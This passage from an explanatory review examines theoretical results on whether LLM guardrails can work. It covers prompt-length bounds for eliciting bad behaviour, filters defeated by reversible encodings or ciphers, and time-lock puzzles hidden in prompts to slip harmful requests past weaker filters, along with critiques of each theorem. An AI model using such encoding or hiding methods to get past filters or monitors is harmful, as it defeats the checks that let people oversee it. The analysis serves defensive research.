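sentences is enough. For the Llama models and behaviours that Wolf and colleagues studied, they estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\ln(1/\alpha) = 20$, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 5.2, or six sentences. If better training made $\alpha$ a million times smaller, the attacker would need only about three more.

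Two common safeguards also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Standing instructions from the developer lengthen it roughly in proportion to their own length. Drawing $n$ answers and returning the best-behaved one adds only $\ln(n)/\beta$ sentences.

In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, the model's behaviour turned bad after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. The evidence is indirect. Nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy that they had fine-tuned on disagreeable statements. Making a model disagreeable is also much easier than getting it to give accurate instructions for a weapon.

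A defender can reject the assumption that some part of the model stays bad after every possible prompt. If training taught a model to recover even in the middle of a long harmful text, no such part would exist. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion, and its main lesson is that making bad behaviour rare does not remove it. It also does not cover a system that can withhold every answer, as VALID can.

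Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length might in theory serve as a guardrail, since attacks on better-aligned models need longer prompts. But their formula gives a length that is sufficient for the attack, and a shorter prompt may also work, so the theorem can't justify any particular cap. They also estimate that a few sentences can be enough, so a protective cap would be too short for most ordinary uses.

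### Forbidden content in disguise

Before the work on decomposition attacks, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* whether a filter can judge a text by its meaning. They first considered programs. Rice's theorem, a classical result about computation, implies that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour is permissible, so no filter can let through all harmless code and block all malware.

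Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. A defender can also accept imperfect verdicts and have the filter block every program it can't verify, which is safe but annoying for programmers.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* extends this argument to guardrails in general, including those that are language models themselves. For certain policies, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs if the model can produce any possible text. Under such a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. However, a guard that makes infinitely many mistakes could still be wrong in only one of a billion ordinary cases. The paper states that its results put no positive lower limit on the average error.

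The second argument in *LLM Censorship* does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose that a user can have the model encode its answer with any reversible code, and that the filter receives only the encoded answer. For any permitted text $a$ and forbidden text $b$ within the length limit, some reversible code turns $b$ into $a$. If the user may know that code, the filter can't rule out that $a$ is an encoding of $b$, so it has to block $a$. The same applies to every permitted text, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

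The argument's weak point is that it lets the attacker choose any code. A code that turns "Once a year" into a recipe for explosives has to contain the recipe, so an attacker who could write it would already have the answer. Realistic attackers would use a general cipher, as Glukhov and colleagues also expect. Encrypted text usually looks random, and a filter can refuse random-looking text, though this would also block users with honest reasons to encode something. VALID would tend to reject such text too, because the guide assigns it a very low probability. A cipher whose output reads like ordinary medical advice could get past both.

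Defenders can also give the filter the prompt along with the answer, as some of Anthropic's systems do, so that it can detect which encoding the user asked for. Models may also encode text poorly, as Claude Opus 4's lower science scores under the disguise attacks suggest. Glukhov and colleagues note that tools for running code would remove much of this difficulty.

The argument works for any maximum length, so it implies no useful limit on length, and it doesn't depend on how much computation the filter has. To avoid the problem, Glukhov and colleagues describe letting the model choose only from a list of pre-approved answers. This guarantees what a single answer can contain, but it makes the model little more than a search engine for the list, and an attacker may still be able to combine several permitted answers.

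### Prompts that a filter has no time to decode

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) replaces the arbitrary code with cryptography. It assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model it protects. This is normal, since a filter as large as the model would double the computation needed for every answer. The paper then constructs a model for which no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

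The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. To solve it, one has to start with a number $r$ and square it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time:

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq.$$

Cryptographers believe that nobody can take a shortcut without knowing the prime numbers $p$ and $q$. The puzzle's maker knows them and can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, if $p = 3$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the solver has to square ten times. The maker calculates that 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 20, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$. With primes of hundreds of digits and a huge $t$, the maker does far less work than the solver.

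The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then takes a program that uses random bits to choose words, and replaces those bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The resulting prompt looks ordinary because well-encrypted data looks random. The specially built model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the request.

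The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that the models people use behave this way. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that was once seen as a theoretical edge case and led to a theft of over \$60 million in 2016. This is a fair warning for anyone who has to filter a model from a source they don't trust, but it is much weaker evidence about a developer's own model, because the developer has no reason to build one that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles.

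A defender can reject other assumptions too. The theorem assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and architecture when in use, but the final Anthropic system described earlier reads the model's internal activity. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts vary a great deal, so it doesn't cover a service that only accepts choices from a menu, where an attacker has no room to hide anything.

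Defenders could also check the answer, which the theorem on prompts doesn't rule out. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filters on answers, but it assumes a kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognise. They concede that filtering answers is trivial if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan with subtly discriminatory effects, whereas an openly written recipe for a nerve agent is closer to the easy case.

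The theorem's limit on computation applies to the defender. An attacker needs little computation to make a puzzle, while a filter must be able to run for nearly as long as the model. The construction also needs a minimum prompt length. If $n$ has 2,048 bits, the puzzle takes up roughly 4,000 random bits. If ordinary text carries about three random bits per token, the puzzle alone would need more than 1,300 tokens, before the request is added. A cap of 500 tokens would then stop this version of the attack, but not the variants in which the attacker and the model already share a secret key, since those need no puzzle.
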